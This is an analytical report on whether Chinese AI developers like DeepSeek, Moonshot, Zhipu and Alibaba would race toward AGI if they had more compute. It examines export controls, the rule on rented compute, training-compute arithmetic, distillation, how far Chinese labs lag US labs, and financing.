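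Liang calls restraint a strategy. He says it keeps the team together and wins goodwill, which raises the chance of reaching AGI. In 2024 he also said that DeepSeek's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. If that is still true, charging higher prices would have helped him less than one might think. Low prices are therefore good evidence that Liang isn't maximising profit, but weak evidence about how fast he wants to pursue AGI.

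DeepSeek also gives away its models, and Liang told investors that it would publish even its strongest ones. Gao Xi, a DeepSeek research engineer, defended this at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November 2026. He said that DeepSeek was competing against time rather than other developers, and that when AGI arrives nobody will care which firm built it, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026). Because Gao spoke publicly, the leaked PDF is not the only evidence of DeepSeek's intent.

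They also show that a firm can pursue AGI aggressively without caring who gets there first. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed, but if DeepSeek had ample compute and kept its promise, its rivals would get each advance soon after DeepSeek made it.

ChinaTalk doubts that Liang is in a hurry. Compulsory projects take up no more than half of a researcher's time at DeepSeek, people rarely work overtime, and Liang says that good ideas need a relaxed atmosphere. This seems at odds with Gao's speech, but the two can be reconciled if Liang is right about what good ideas need. ChinaTalk also notes that nobody raised the dangers of AGI in four hours, so safety concerns are unlikely to explain the relaxed pace.

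Liang told investors that he wanted both pure research and a sound business, and that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could support itself by selling access to its models. He is preparing for a stock-market listing in 2027, and public shareholders may eventually like that plan more than he does. For now he has voting control, a record that goes back to 2021 and a stated wish to train larger models. DeepSeek is the most likely of the Chinese firms to use new chips to pursue AGI.

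### The other model makers

About a dozen other companies are relevant to this question. In its early 2025 debate, ChinaTalk collected what several of their leaders had said about AGI. These statements are old enough that the founders may have changed course since. The table sets them beside something each company has done that required a sacrifice. "Unclear" means that the company's actions are a better guide than any aim it has declared.

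| Firm | Position on AGI | Costly action | What the action suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin: the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years | Trains flagship models at a loss | Ambition, or the need to keep raising money |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Tang Jie: plan for AGI and aim to lead the world | Trains flagship models at a loss | The same |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie: the road to AGI is like the Long March | Trains flagship models at a loss | The same |
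| Baidu | Robin Li: today's best AI is far from AGI | Expands its robotaxi service abroad | Applications first |
| 01.AI | Has retreated from the contest | Backed away from foundation models | Not in the race |
| ByteDance | Unclear | Cut its flagship model's price to match DeepSeek's in 2024 | A fight for customers |
| Tencent | Unclear | Let DeepSeek's model into WeChat | Willing to use a rival's model |
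| Huawei | Unclear | Sells scarce AI chips to other developers | A supplier's interests |
| StepFun | Unclear | Maintains its own family of models | Little either way |
| Xiaomi | Unclear | Built its MiMo models although free ones existed | More than a quick product |
| Meituan | Unclear | Trained LongCat 2.0 on Chinese chips alone | Long-term commitment to models |

Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are the most likely to join DeepSeek in pursuing AGI aggressively. Their founders have talked about AGI in terms as strong as Liang's, and unlike Alibaba they have no large older business to distract them. But they lack Liang's independence. They rely on outside investors, so their large training runs may be driven as much by the need to raise money as by ambition. Liang, a competitor, also doubts Zhipu's sincerity in publishing its models. He told investors that Zhipu does so because it feels forced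 to, while DeepSeek does so by choice.

Baidu and 01.AI are easier to classify. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that nobody yet knows how to reach AGI. If he believes that, he has little reason to bet the company on it, though he could change his mind if a rival came close. 01.AI, the start-up of the investor Kai-Fu Lee, was once one of China's hopes for a home-grown frontier model. Its retreat from that goal may reflect a lack of money as much as a lack of interest, because training foundation models is ruinously expensive for a small firm whose rivals release theirs for free.

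ByteDance may be the most important company in the "unclear" group, because it has the profits to fund a serious AGI programme alongside its consumer products. Its Seed research group could be aiming at AGI even if the rest of the company is not. ByteDance's visible work is spread across the Doubao chatbot, a phone whose assistant can operate apps, and Seedance, one of the best video generators in the world. Liang deliberately leaves out video generation because he thinks it is off the path to AGI. With these products, ByteDance is competing for people's attention, which is how it has always made its money.

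Tencent added DeepSeek's model to WeChat, its most valuable product, in early 2025. This may suggest that Tencent didn't consider its own model the key to its future, but users were also asking for DeepSeek at the time. Huawei supplies its newest AI chips to DeepSeek and, in larger numbers, to bigger internet companies. Like Alibaba with its T-Head chips, Huawei is selling what it would need most in a race to AGI.

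The newcomers are the most puzzling, because their main businesses are not AI. Osawa, in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash deciding to build large language models from scratch. Xiaomi, which makes phones and more than a hundred other products, released its first MiMo model in 2025. Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that within a year MiMo accounted for nearly a fifth of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. LongCat 2.0, from the food delivery company Meituan, was released in June 2026 and reached OpenRouter's top three within the month.

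Neither company needed to do this to have good AI in its products, because DeepSeek and Alibaba give capable models away. Liang attributes it to a belief, which he says everybody in China shares, that the profit margins are high. He expects many companies to stop when they learn otherwise, leaving three or four serious competitors. If he is right, most of the newcomers are looking for a profitable business and will leave when they fail to find one, though a few may find that they like the research.

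### Several races, or one race without enough chips?

Brookings says that most Chinese developers compete to make models efficient, get people to adopt them and build AI into physical machines, more than to reach AGI, and that Liang and Wu are exceptions. Gul similarly contrasts American "moonshot attempts" at AGI with a Chinese concern for practical uses. Part of this difference comes from necessity, as Brookings grants, and that part would disappear if the compute shortage ended.

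Work on efficiency is the weakest evidence that Chinese firms are in a separate race, because a firm racing toward AGI with too few chips would need it too. DeepSeek has a sparse attention method, which saves work by letting a model consider only selected parts of a long text. Moonshot has found a way to train a reasoning model that runs on very low-precision numbers. Liang told investors that he wants such savings because lowering the cost of each unit of computation lets DeepSeek train a larger model on the chips it has.

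Adoption is more ambiguous. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for its customer service. Open-weight models run on users' own machines, so a developer that is short of chips can reach millions of people it couldn't serve itself. But many of these companies do seem to want users for their own sake.

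Three developers on the Wuzhen panel explained why they publish their work. Gao said the answer was simple and that DeepSeek did it for AGI. Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Qwen's language models, talked about faster innovation, wider access, and uses such as minority languages and unusual hardware. Feng Wen of MiniMax talked about letting other developers learn from the company's experiments. In 聯合新聞網's *AI開源助攻AGI發展？* (2026), only Gao gave AGI as his reason. Liu's chief executive has promised superintelligence, so either the Qwen team doesn't yet mention that goal in its speeches or Liu thought the audience would prefer to hear about access.

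The third race, to put AI into machines, is the hardest to explain by a shortage of chips. China makes cars, drones and humanoid robots cheaply and in large numbers, and it would still do so if it could buy Nvidia's best chips. This looks like a real preference, and a sensible one. But most of the companies leading this race are carmakers and robot makers, such as BYD, XPeng and Unitree, so we can learn little from them about what Moonshot would do with 100,000 more chips. Among the big model developers, Baidu and Xiaomi show this preference most clearly, while DeepSeek leaves robots until last.

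Brookings's picture, in which Chinese firms mainly want applications, fits events in 2026 less well than it fits the industry's earlier behaviour. If it were right, one would expect a worsening chip shortage and excellent free models to push firms out of training and into products. 01.AI had already made that move, but Xiaomi and Meituan moved into training, and Meituan did so without any Nvidia hardware, which made training harder. Alibaba gave its best new chips to model development first. As the American rule on overseas computing approached, developers of large models reported delays to their next flagships, so they were still trying to build them.

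None of this proves that they want AGI. A company can train a large general-purpose model to sell coding tools, or out of national pride or fear of depending on a rival. But the year's events show that Chinese demand for large training runs is stronger than Brookings's phrase "a different game" suggests. Brookings is probably right about the typical Chinese AI company. Its claim is weaker for the five or six that train the largest models, and those are the ones that would receive the compute.

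### Why one firm could be enough

For a forecaster, the typical company matters less than the most committed one. Let $p_i$ be the probability that firm $i$ would pursue AGI aggressively if it had enough compute. If the firms decide independently, then

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-\prod_i (1-p_i)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $p$ is 60% for DeepSeek, 30% for Alibaba and 5% for each of ten other firms, and that the firms decide independently. The probability that at least one would race is then 83%, even though most of them wouldn't want to and on average only 1.4 of the twelve would.

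The firms don't really decide independently, because they have the same government, share many investors and watch one another closely. If whatever stopped DeepSeek would also stop everyone else, the figure falls to DeepSeek's own 60%. It can't fall below that unless DeepSeek's probability also falls, so the figure depends heavily on Liang.

The formula also assumes that the willing firm gets the chips. More compute for China as a whole might not give any one company enough, because so many of them train models. Liang complained to investors that this is wasteful, because the United States has perhaps three serious developers of foundation models while China has far too many, all doing the same work. Estimates of the compute gap hint at the same problem, because the American advantage is larger between the top labs (16 to 1) than between the two countries (9 to 1). Different people produced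 the two figures, so they may not be comparable. If they are, the leading Chinese labs' share of their country's compute is a little over half the leading American labs' share of theirs.

A new supply of chips might therefore go mainly to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which can pay the most, and leave DeepSeek with few more than it has now. Whether China pursued AGI aggressively would then depend on companies whose aims are much less clear than Liang's. If instead the field shrinks to three or four companies, as Liang expects, and DeepSeek is among them, the same number of chips would contribute much more to the pursuit of AGI.

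## Is it chips or research ability that holds Chinese firms back?

New chips lead to a push for AGI only if the firms that get them can turn them into better models. Compute probably explains most of the gap between China and the United States. Liang Wenfeng goes further. According to unconfirmed minutes of his May 2026 meeting with investors, reported in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, he attributed every difference between the two countries in talent, models and applications to a difference in computing power. That is too strong, and some of his other answers that day contradict it.

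### The case for chips

DeepSeek believes it is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, or up to two years according to other accounts of the meeting. It claims comparable results with about one-twentieth of their compute. It had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, but most had arrived within the previous two months, so it had built its best-known models with far fewer.

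Liang had a reason to blame hardware, but people at other firms agree with him. At AGI-Next, a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba's Qwen, estimated that the US had a ten- to hundredfold advantage in compute. He added that Qwen used most of its compute to meet delivery requirements, while American labs put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

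If he is right, the gap in research compute is larger than the gap in total compute. Suppose an American lab has ten times as much compute as Qwen and uses half of it for research, while Qwen uses a tenth of its own (the shares are invented). The American lab then has fifty times as much research compute.

### What 20,000 chips can train

The approximation used earlier for Qwen 5's training compute, $C \approx 6\,N_{\text{active}}\,D$, works well where parameter and token counts are public. For example, DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $3.4\times10^{24}$.

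Liang told investors that the largest models have about 800 billion active parameters, while China's best have tens of billions. American labs haven't confirmed his figure. For comparison, we can assume that the large model has 800 billion active parameters and the small one 50 billion, that both train on 30 trillion tokens, and that each chip reaches 40% of its theoretical speed. An H100, one of Nvidia's main training chips, has a theoretical speed of about $9.9\times10^{14}$ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 20,000 of them running at 40% deliver about $7.9\times10^{18}$. The H20, which Nvidia weakened so it could be sold in China, has about 15% of the H100's theoretical speed.

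| Active parameters | Training FLOP | Time on 20,000 H100s | Time on 20,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | $9.0\times10^{24}$ | 13 days | 3 months |
| 800 billion | $1.4\times10^{26}$ | 7 months | almost 4 years |

If DeepSeek's chips were as good as H100s, it could in principle train a model of the largest size on the chips it already has, but it would have to stop its experiments and turn away its users for seven months. By then, the frontier would have grown by a factor of 2.2, at the usual rate of fourfold a year. In the same time, DeepSeek could instead train sixteen of the smaller models and learn something from each. A lab with twenty times as many chips would finish the large model in eleven days.

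Liang's view was more pessimistic than this arithmetic. He said DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model of that size even if it spent all its new funding on compute. He may have been counting the experiments that come before a big run and the cost of serving the model. His chips may also be weaker than H100s, because "H-series" also includes the H20.

Chinese training runs in 2025 were small by Epoch AI's estimates. DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, Zhipu's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's large Qwen3 each took between $4.0\times10^{24}$ and $4.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP, about a fifth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 two years earlier. Epoch's more speculative estimates are $1.5\times10^{25}$ FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, $6.6\times10^{25}$ for GPT-5 and $5\times10^{26}$ for xAI's Grok 4.

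A run of $4.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP would take only a week on 20,000 H100s. Alibaba has one of the largest clouds in Asia, so it could probably have put together a cluster that would do more than that in a few months. Either its chips were too weak or too scattered for a larger run, or it preferred to use them for experiments and customers.

### When chips were freely on sale

Before October 2022, Chinese firms could buy any chip that Nvidia sold. They announced some enormous models, but most of these used little compute.

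Alibaba's M6-10T, from late 2021, had 10 trillion parameters, as many as the company now projects for Qwen 5. According to the paper on the model, of which Lin was first author, the team trained it on 512 GPUs in ten days. Even at full theoretical speed, those GPUs, Nvidia V100s, would have done only $5.5\times10^{22}$ operations, less than a fifth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-3 in 2020. M6-10T's mixture-of-experts design made it possible to train so many parameters with so little compute.

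Wu Dao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced in June 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. But it was a mixture of experts, so it used only some of those parameters for each token, and the Academy published little about how long it trained the model. Huawei's PanGu-α used all of its 200 billion parameters for every token, but Huawei trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, for a total near $5\times10^{22}$ FLOP. Huawei did the training on 2,048 of its own Ascend chips.

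Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan used the most compute of these efforts. It had 260 billion parameters, all active. If Baidu trained it on as much text as GPT-3, it needed about $4.7\times10^{23}$ FLOP, one and a half times GPT-3's total. A few months later, Google's PaLM used about $2.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP.

A shortage of chips can't explain why Chinese firms didn't lead AI development before the US export controls, so that period counts against the view that they would have led without the controls. High-Flyer, which had 10,000 A100s, was an exception, and most American companies weren't training at Google's scale either. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the controls began, so Chinese firms never had unrestricted access to chips once the value of a large training run was clear to everybody. Their behaviour before 2022 is good evidence that they don't bet on unproven ideas, but it doesn't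 show what they would do with plenty of chips now.

### What firms did with the chips they could still get

Nvidia responded to the first controls with the A800 and H800, which did as much arithmetic as the banned chips but exchanged data with each other more slowly. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and wrote low-level software to work around the slow links. Washington banned those chips too in October 2023, which left the H20. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, so it suits running finished models better than training new ones.

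When Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, it said that the model could run on eight H20 chips, that the company already had enough computing power, and that it didn't plan to buy more chips, according to Forbes Ukraine, which cited CNBC. This suggests that not every Chinese lab has been desperate for compute. Zhipu had good reasons to play down any shortage, because it was preparing to list its shares and had recently landed on an American trade blacklist. Still, a firm racing for AGI would have been unlikely to say it had enough compute.

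Beijing blocked imports of the H200, so there was no test of what Chinese firms would do with it inside China. They clearly wanted it for use abroad, though. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, returned the applications without acting on them.

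Chinese firms could rent advanced chips more easily than they could buy them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an October 2023 rule prohibited exporting advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't expressly address renting out computing time. BIS had previously advised that a provider of computing capacity wasn't exporting anything to its user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

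ChinaTalk estimates that in November 2026 rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute, but a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models. It puts that third at roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents, about what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese labs had used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled, for six leading models.

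These estimates also help settle how much scattered clusters matter. If rented chips are a fifth of China's total compute and a third of its useful compute, then at most 60% of the total is useful. The other two-fifths or more is in clusters or chips that can't train frontier models. Putting that compute to use would raise the useful total by perhaps two-thirds or somewhat more, but the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones.

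The concentration of compute within China may matter more. A third of the useful compute is 1.2 million H100 equivalents, so the total is about 3.6 million. DeepSeek's 20,000 chips would be just over half a percent of that. The estimates come from different months and the minutes are unconfirmed, but the difference is too large for either problem to explain. If chips already in China were transferred to DeepSeek, it could have many times more compute without China importing any more.

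Chinese chips can now replace some of the lost supply. Zhipu claims that GLM-Image, an image generator from January 2026, was the first Chinese model trained entirely on domestic chips (TrendForce, citing Bloomberg). According to the minutes, DeepSeek's programming language for Huawei's Ascend chips keeps performance losses to 1% or 2%, and Liang considers Huawei's new 950 SuperPod comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price. He thinks the main problem is how many Huawei can make.

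Ahmed compares single chips, and by that measure Huawei looks much further behind. Its upcoming Ascend 950DT does 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin does 50 quadrillion. Both accounts can be accurate, because Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting many of them. A 384-chip system that it showed in July 2025 beat an Nvidia system on some measures, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*, but the Nvidia system had only 72 chips. This approach works if Huawei can make enough chips and if thousands of them can run together for months without failing. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that 2027 would be a critical year for finding out. The next Qwen model will be the same kind of test for Alibaba's own chips.

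### The rule on rented compute

Under the November 2026 rule, a foreign data centre needs a licence to give a Chinese company more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres combined, even when the company rents through an intermediary. On 760 H100s, the 50-billion-parameter model in the table would take almost a year to train, and the 800-billion-parameter one would take about fifteen years.

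It is too early to see the rule's effect in finished models. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which would have about 3 trillion parameters, missed its November date, but the rule can hardly have caused the delay, because existing providers have until February to get a licence. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. In the meantime, Zhipu has released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

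Moonshot is more exposed, because it rents the computers it trains on and prefers overseas providers. One person estimated that Kimi K4, its next flagship, could slip to mid-2027. Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, has looked harder for capacity in Europe, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. It would not need to search for more compute if it were content to sell its existing models, so at Moonshot, at least, compute is limiting a determined effort to develop new ones.

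ChinaTalk estimates that the rule would add six months to the American lead in compute, which is not the same as six months in capability. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops delays the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay means stopping roughly half. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule fully, and points to an exemption for systems that recommend content, which ByteDance might stretch. The rule also doesn't yet cover data centres in the United States.

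### What chips don't explain

The Chinese firms with the most chips don't have the best models, so compute doesn't decide everything. According to Ahmed, the leading Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index in late November 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the start-up Moonshot. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent almost certainly have far more compute than Moonshot. ByteDance alone appears to provide 69% of the revenue of the company that runs the two largest rented sites in Malaysia.

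The American firm xAI used about $3.5\times10^{26}$ FLOP for Grok 3, almost 90 times Epoch's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, yet the two models score about the same on Epoch's general index (138.7 and 139.3). This is partly because DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length before it answers, a method that helped make up for using much less compute.

Distillation is harder to interpret. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had detected nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models in suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. OpenAI has accused people linked to Moonshot of distillation. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits its own changes to the architecture. Reuters journalists also concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of American ones, after reviewing more than 300 Chinese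 papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*.

If each of the 200 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (an assumption), they would total 0.4 trillion tokens, little more than 1% of the 30 trillion in the worked example. That is too little to build a large model's basic abilities but a great deal for refining them, which suggests that labs use distillation for refinement. A lab might distil because it can't design good training tasks, or because it can't afford the experts who write them and the compute to train on them. Only the first would be a lack of research ability, but in either case the lab depends on someone else having done the work first. A person with knowledge of Moonshot told Reuters that the company turned to models from Google and Meta as Claude and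 OpenAI's models became harder to copy from.

Liang's remarks on data are the clearest admission that chips aren't the only constraint. In Momentum Works' translation, he says the gap in refining models comes mainly from high-quality, expert-labelled data, which Chinese labs had been working on for only about six months. He says that neither money nor chips limits how fast this work goes, and that Chinese labs will have largely solved the problem within a year. But in another answer at the same meeting, he says DeepSeek can't afford so much high-quality labelling. Perhaps he meant that DeepSeek can't match American budgets but is already expanding its labelling as fast as it can train people. Whether the limit is money or training, more chips wouldn't supply the missing data.

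### Talent and the habit of following

China doesn't seem to lack capable researchers. Liang told investors that the shortage of AI talent was temporary and had already eased. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford's AI Index, reports that China accounted for 41% of the top research papers, although the United States produced more of the important models, 50 to China's 30.

Chinese labs also invent useful things. At AGI-Next, Moonshot's founder Yang Zhilin said his team had used Muon, a newer method of adjusting a model's parameters during training, to learn as much from half the tokens. Muon had made large models unstable, so the team added QK-Clip, a technique that keeps certain internal values from growing too large, and then trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 without trouble. Moonshot's next design, Kimi Linear, replaces much of the compute-intensive comparison of every token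 with every other. Yang said it was more accurate and 6 to 10 times faster on long tasks.

Halving the number of training tokens ($D$ in the training formula) halves the compute needed, so it helps that run as much as doubling the chips. A 16-to-1 compute gap is four doublings, so one such improvement from Moonshot closes about a quarter of the gap, measured in doublings, until US firms adopt it. They can do so quickly because Moonshot publishes its methods.

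Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and now leads AI research at Tencent, thinks the real weakness is an unwillingness to take risks. He told the conference that once somebody has shown something can be done, Chinese teams can usually work out how within months, but that few want to explore long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether success is possible. He attributes this to the economy, the business environment and the culture. Lin said much the same about wealthy Chinese investors. The record before 2022 fits this view well.

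More chips might make researchers bolder, because a failed experiment matters less when there are chips to spare. Liang thinks exploratory research needs few chips, while Lin thinks American labs are ahead partly because they can use so much compute on research that may lead nowhere. Lin has the better evidence. OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, and it probably wouldn't have done that if ideas alone were enough.

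Losing researchers can also hold a firm back, because even a large shipment of chips can't immediately replace a team that knows how to use them. Lin resigned from Qwen on 4 March 2026, and several core members followed, according to EqualOcean's *Computing power is productivity* (2026).

### How far behind are they?

The measured gaps are smaller than DeepSeek's own estimate, and they cover different periods and sets of models. Epoch AI's seven-month figure is an average since 2023, during which the gap ranged from four to fourteen months. It is based on a general index that combines many benchmarks into one score. A later Epoch AI comparison found that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, were an average of four months behind closed models in 2026.

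Two studies cover only cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open models on 70 hacking and defence tasks and on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on the separate tasks and seven on the long attack, though AISI considers the second result weaker because it rests on fewer tests. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that gap for the newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch's cyber index. Ahmed presents Barry's result as a gap in general intelligence, but the index measures only cyber ability.

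Mozilla, which promotes open software, estimates a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. All these figures depend on the choice of tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks for models of every period, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

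The most recent figure uses an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best public closed model. When Moonshot released it a month earlier, the gap was 64 days. The gap grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open model. If nobody does so until July 2027, roughly when K4 may arrive, the gap will reach about ten months by then.

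On Artificial Analysis's main index, the same Kimi model scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. That gap looks like a lag of much more than three months, but Anthropic had only just released its model, so a large jump in score corresponded to little time. Artificial Analysis had also changed the tests.

All of these measures may make the Chinese labs look somewhat closer to the American labs than they are. They compare publicly available models, and American labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned in January that Chinese successes with open models could hide a widening gap, because most American models are closed.

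### How much would more compute close the gap?

A simple model helps to connect the compute gap with the lag. Let $r$ be the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, and $g$ the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year. The follower's lag in years is then

$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}$$

Growth in training compute contributes a factor of four to $g$. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, which is close to published estimates, then $g$ is 12. A ratio of 20, DeepSeek's figure, gives a lag of 14 or 15 months, in the middle of Liang's range of 12 to 18. A ratio of 16 gives 13 months, the same as the Institute for Progress's estimate. So the hardware gap alone could account for a lag of about a year.

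The model's lag is 13 months, but the actual lag is three to seven, because Chinese labs copy, distil and economise. If the ratio fell to 3, as in Rhodium Group's most generous projection for 2030, the model's lag would fall to about 5 months. The actual lag wouldn't shrink by the same eight months, because it is already shorter than that. Much of the current benefit of distillation is that it saves compute, so a firm with more chips would gain less from it. A follower also has less to copy as it gets closer to the leader.

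A reasonable guess is that ample compute would bring the best Chinese labs to within one to three months of the frontier. Getting that close would probably take a year or more after the chips arrived, because the labs would need time to build large clusters, learn to run them and finish their labelling. The comparison between Moonshot and its richer rivals suggests that firms with weaker teams would gain less.

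Taking the lead would be harder. According to Business Today (2026), Lin put the chance of any Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic through a fundamental breakthrough in the next three to five years at less than 20%. He was assuming a chip shortage similar to the present one. The chance would surely be higher if Chinese firms had as many chips as American firms, but a firm at the frontier has nobody to follow, so Yao's complaint about risk-taking would matter most there.

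That could change if AI systems take over more of the research, as Liang expects. The systems that propose and test ideas would run on chips, and a lab with sixteen times the compute could run sixteen times as many of them. Compute would then explain even more of the gap, and a firm that gained plenty of it would depend less on human researchers willing to take risks.

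## Could Chinese firms pay for it?

"Enough compute" can mean that a firm is free to buy as many chips as it wants, or that it already owns them. People who ask what DeepSeek would do with a million chips usually assume it owns them. But if export controls ended or Huawei's output surged, DeepSeek would still have to find the money to buy the chips.

### How big is the bill?

In *Examining China's AI Financing*, published by Rhodium Group in September 2026, Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright surveyed 13 companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the three big telecom operators, Zhipu and MiniMax. Tian and Wright expect Chinese AI companies' capital spending on AI infrastructure to rise by 103% in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. These totals seem to cover more than the surveyed firms, because Rhodium says ByteDance's upgraded plan contributes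 most to the 2026 increase, and ByteDance isn't one of the 13.

Rhodium puts the Chinese build-out at 15% to 20% of the American one. To match the Americans, Chinese firms would have to spend, in billions of yuan a year, between

$$\frac{932}{0.20}\approx 4{,}700 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{932}{0.15}\approx 6{,}200$$

The table compares this with the money available. The equity figure comes from Rhodium, as reported in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). ByteDance took in $120 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a headline beside 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*. The revenue row is extrapolated from that figure and from Alibaba's and Tencent's revenue in the September quarter.

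| | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Matching the US build-out for one year | 4,700 to 6,200 |
| Yearly revenue of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent combined | about 3,500 |
| Chinese AI capex in 2026 | 932 |
| Equity investment in Chinese AI in 2026, up to 21 August | 282 |
| Yearly revenue from Chinese AI models | about 72 |
| Free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, first half of 2026 | −16 |

China's three biggest internet companies could hand over everything their customers pay them and still not cover the bill.

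Other estimates of the gap are similar. Moody's expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend about $140 billion in 2026 and six American ones to spend more than $785 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. A team linked to the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think-tank, puts Chinese spending higher, at about a quarter of American spending, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026). But the team's $220 billion for China includes $60 billion for training and running models. The remaining $160 billion of capex is 19% of its American figure, which is within Rhodium's range.

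The sum probably overstates what Chinese firms would need to buy, because they are shorter of chips than of buildings and power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, over 40% of the United States' 56. It also finds that one company rents a fifth of the Chinese total, and capex figures leave out that rent.

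More importantly, a single firm can pursue AGI for far less than the whole American industry spends. Its costs would depend heavily on what it had to pay for chips.

### Why Wright thinks money will matter more than chips

Wright told The New York Times that financing constraints will probably be more decisive than the chip shortage in the long run. One reason, according to 聯合新聞網's *屋漏偏逢連夜雨 紐時：大陸發展AI雄心正遭遇資金困境*, is that he sees the mismatch between revenue and capital spending as arguably worse in China than in the United States. Rhodium counts about $10.7 billion in annual recurring revenue (roughly, the latest month's revenue times twelve) at seven Chinese developers, less than 8% of this year's capital spending.

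In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $105 billion a year, or 13% of the roughly $800 billion that Rhodium expects American data-centre investment to reach. The mismatch between revenue and investment is worse in China, but by less than a factor of two.

Both percentages also leave out most of the revenue from the machines, because cloud companies rent them to other customers. Rhodium counts $2.4 billion a year in revenue from Alibaba's models, but Alibaba's AI products as a whole brought in $1.8 billion in the June quarter, an annual rate about three times as high.

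Wright also considers where firms can find money when revenue falls short. Alibaba and Tencent support their AI spending with shopping, games and advertising, but Chinese households are spending cautiously. Chinese firms have not yet turned to the bond market, so they rely on bank loans and selling shares. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026), Wright expects the labs to depend heavily on a favourable stock market, which he says has historically been hard to count on in China.

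Wright (2026) had already argued in *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* that the country's banks and public finances are becoming less able to support growth, and his AI forecast fits that gloomier view. The forecast is less convincing to anyone who expects Chinese consumers to recover.

### Who has money to spend

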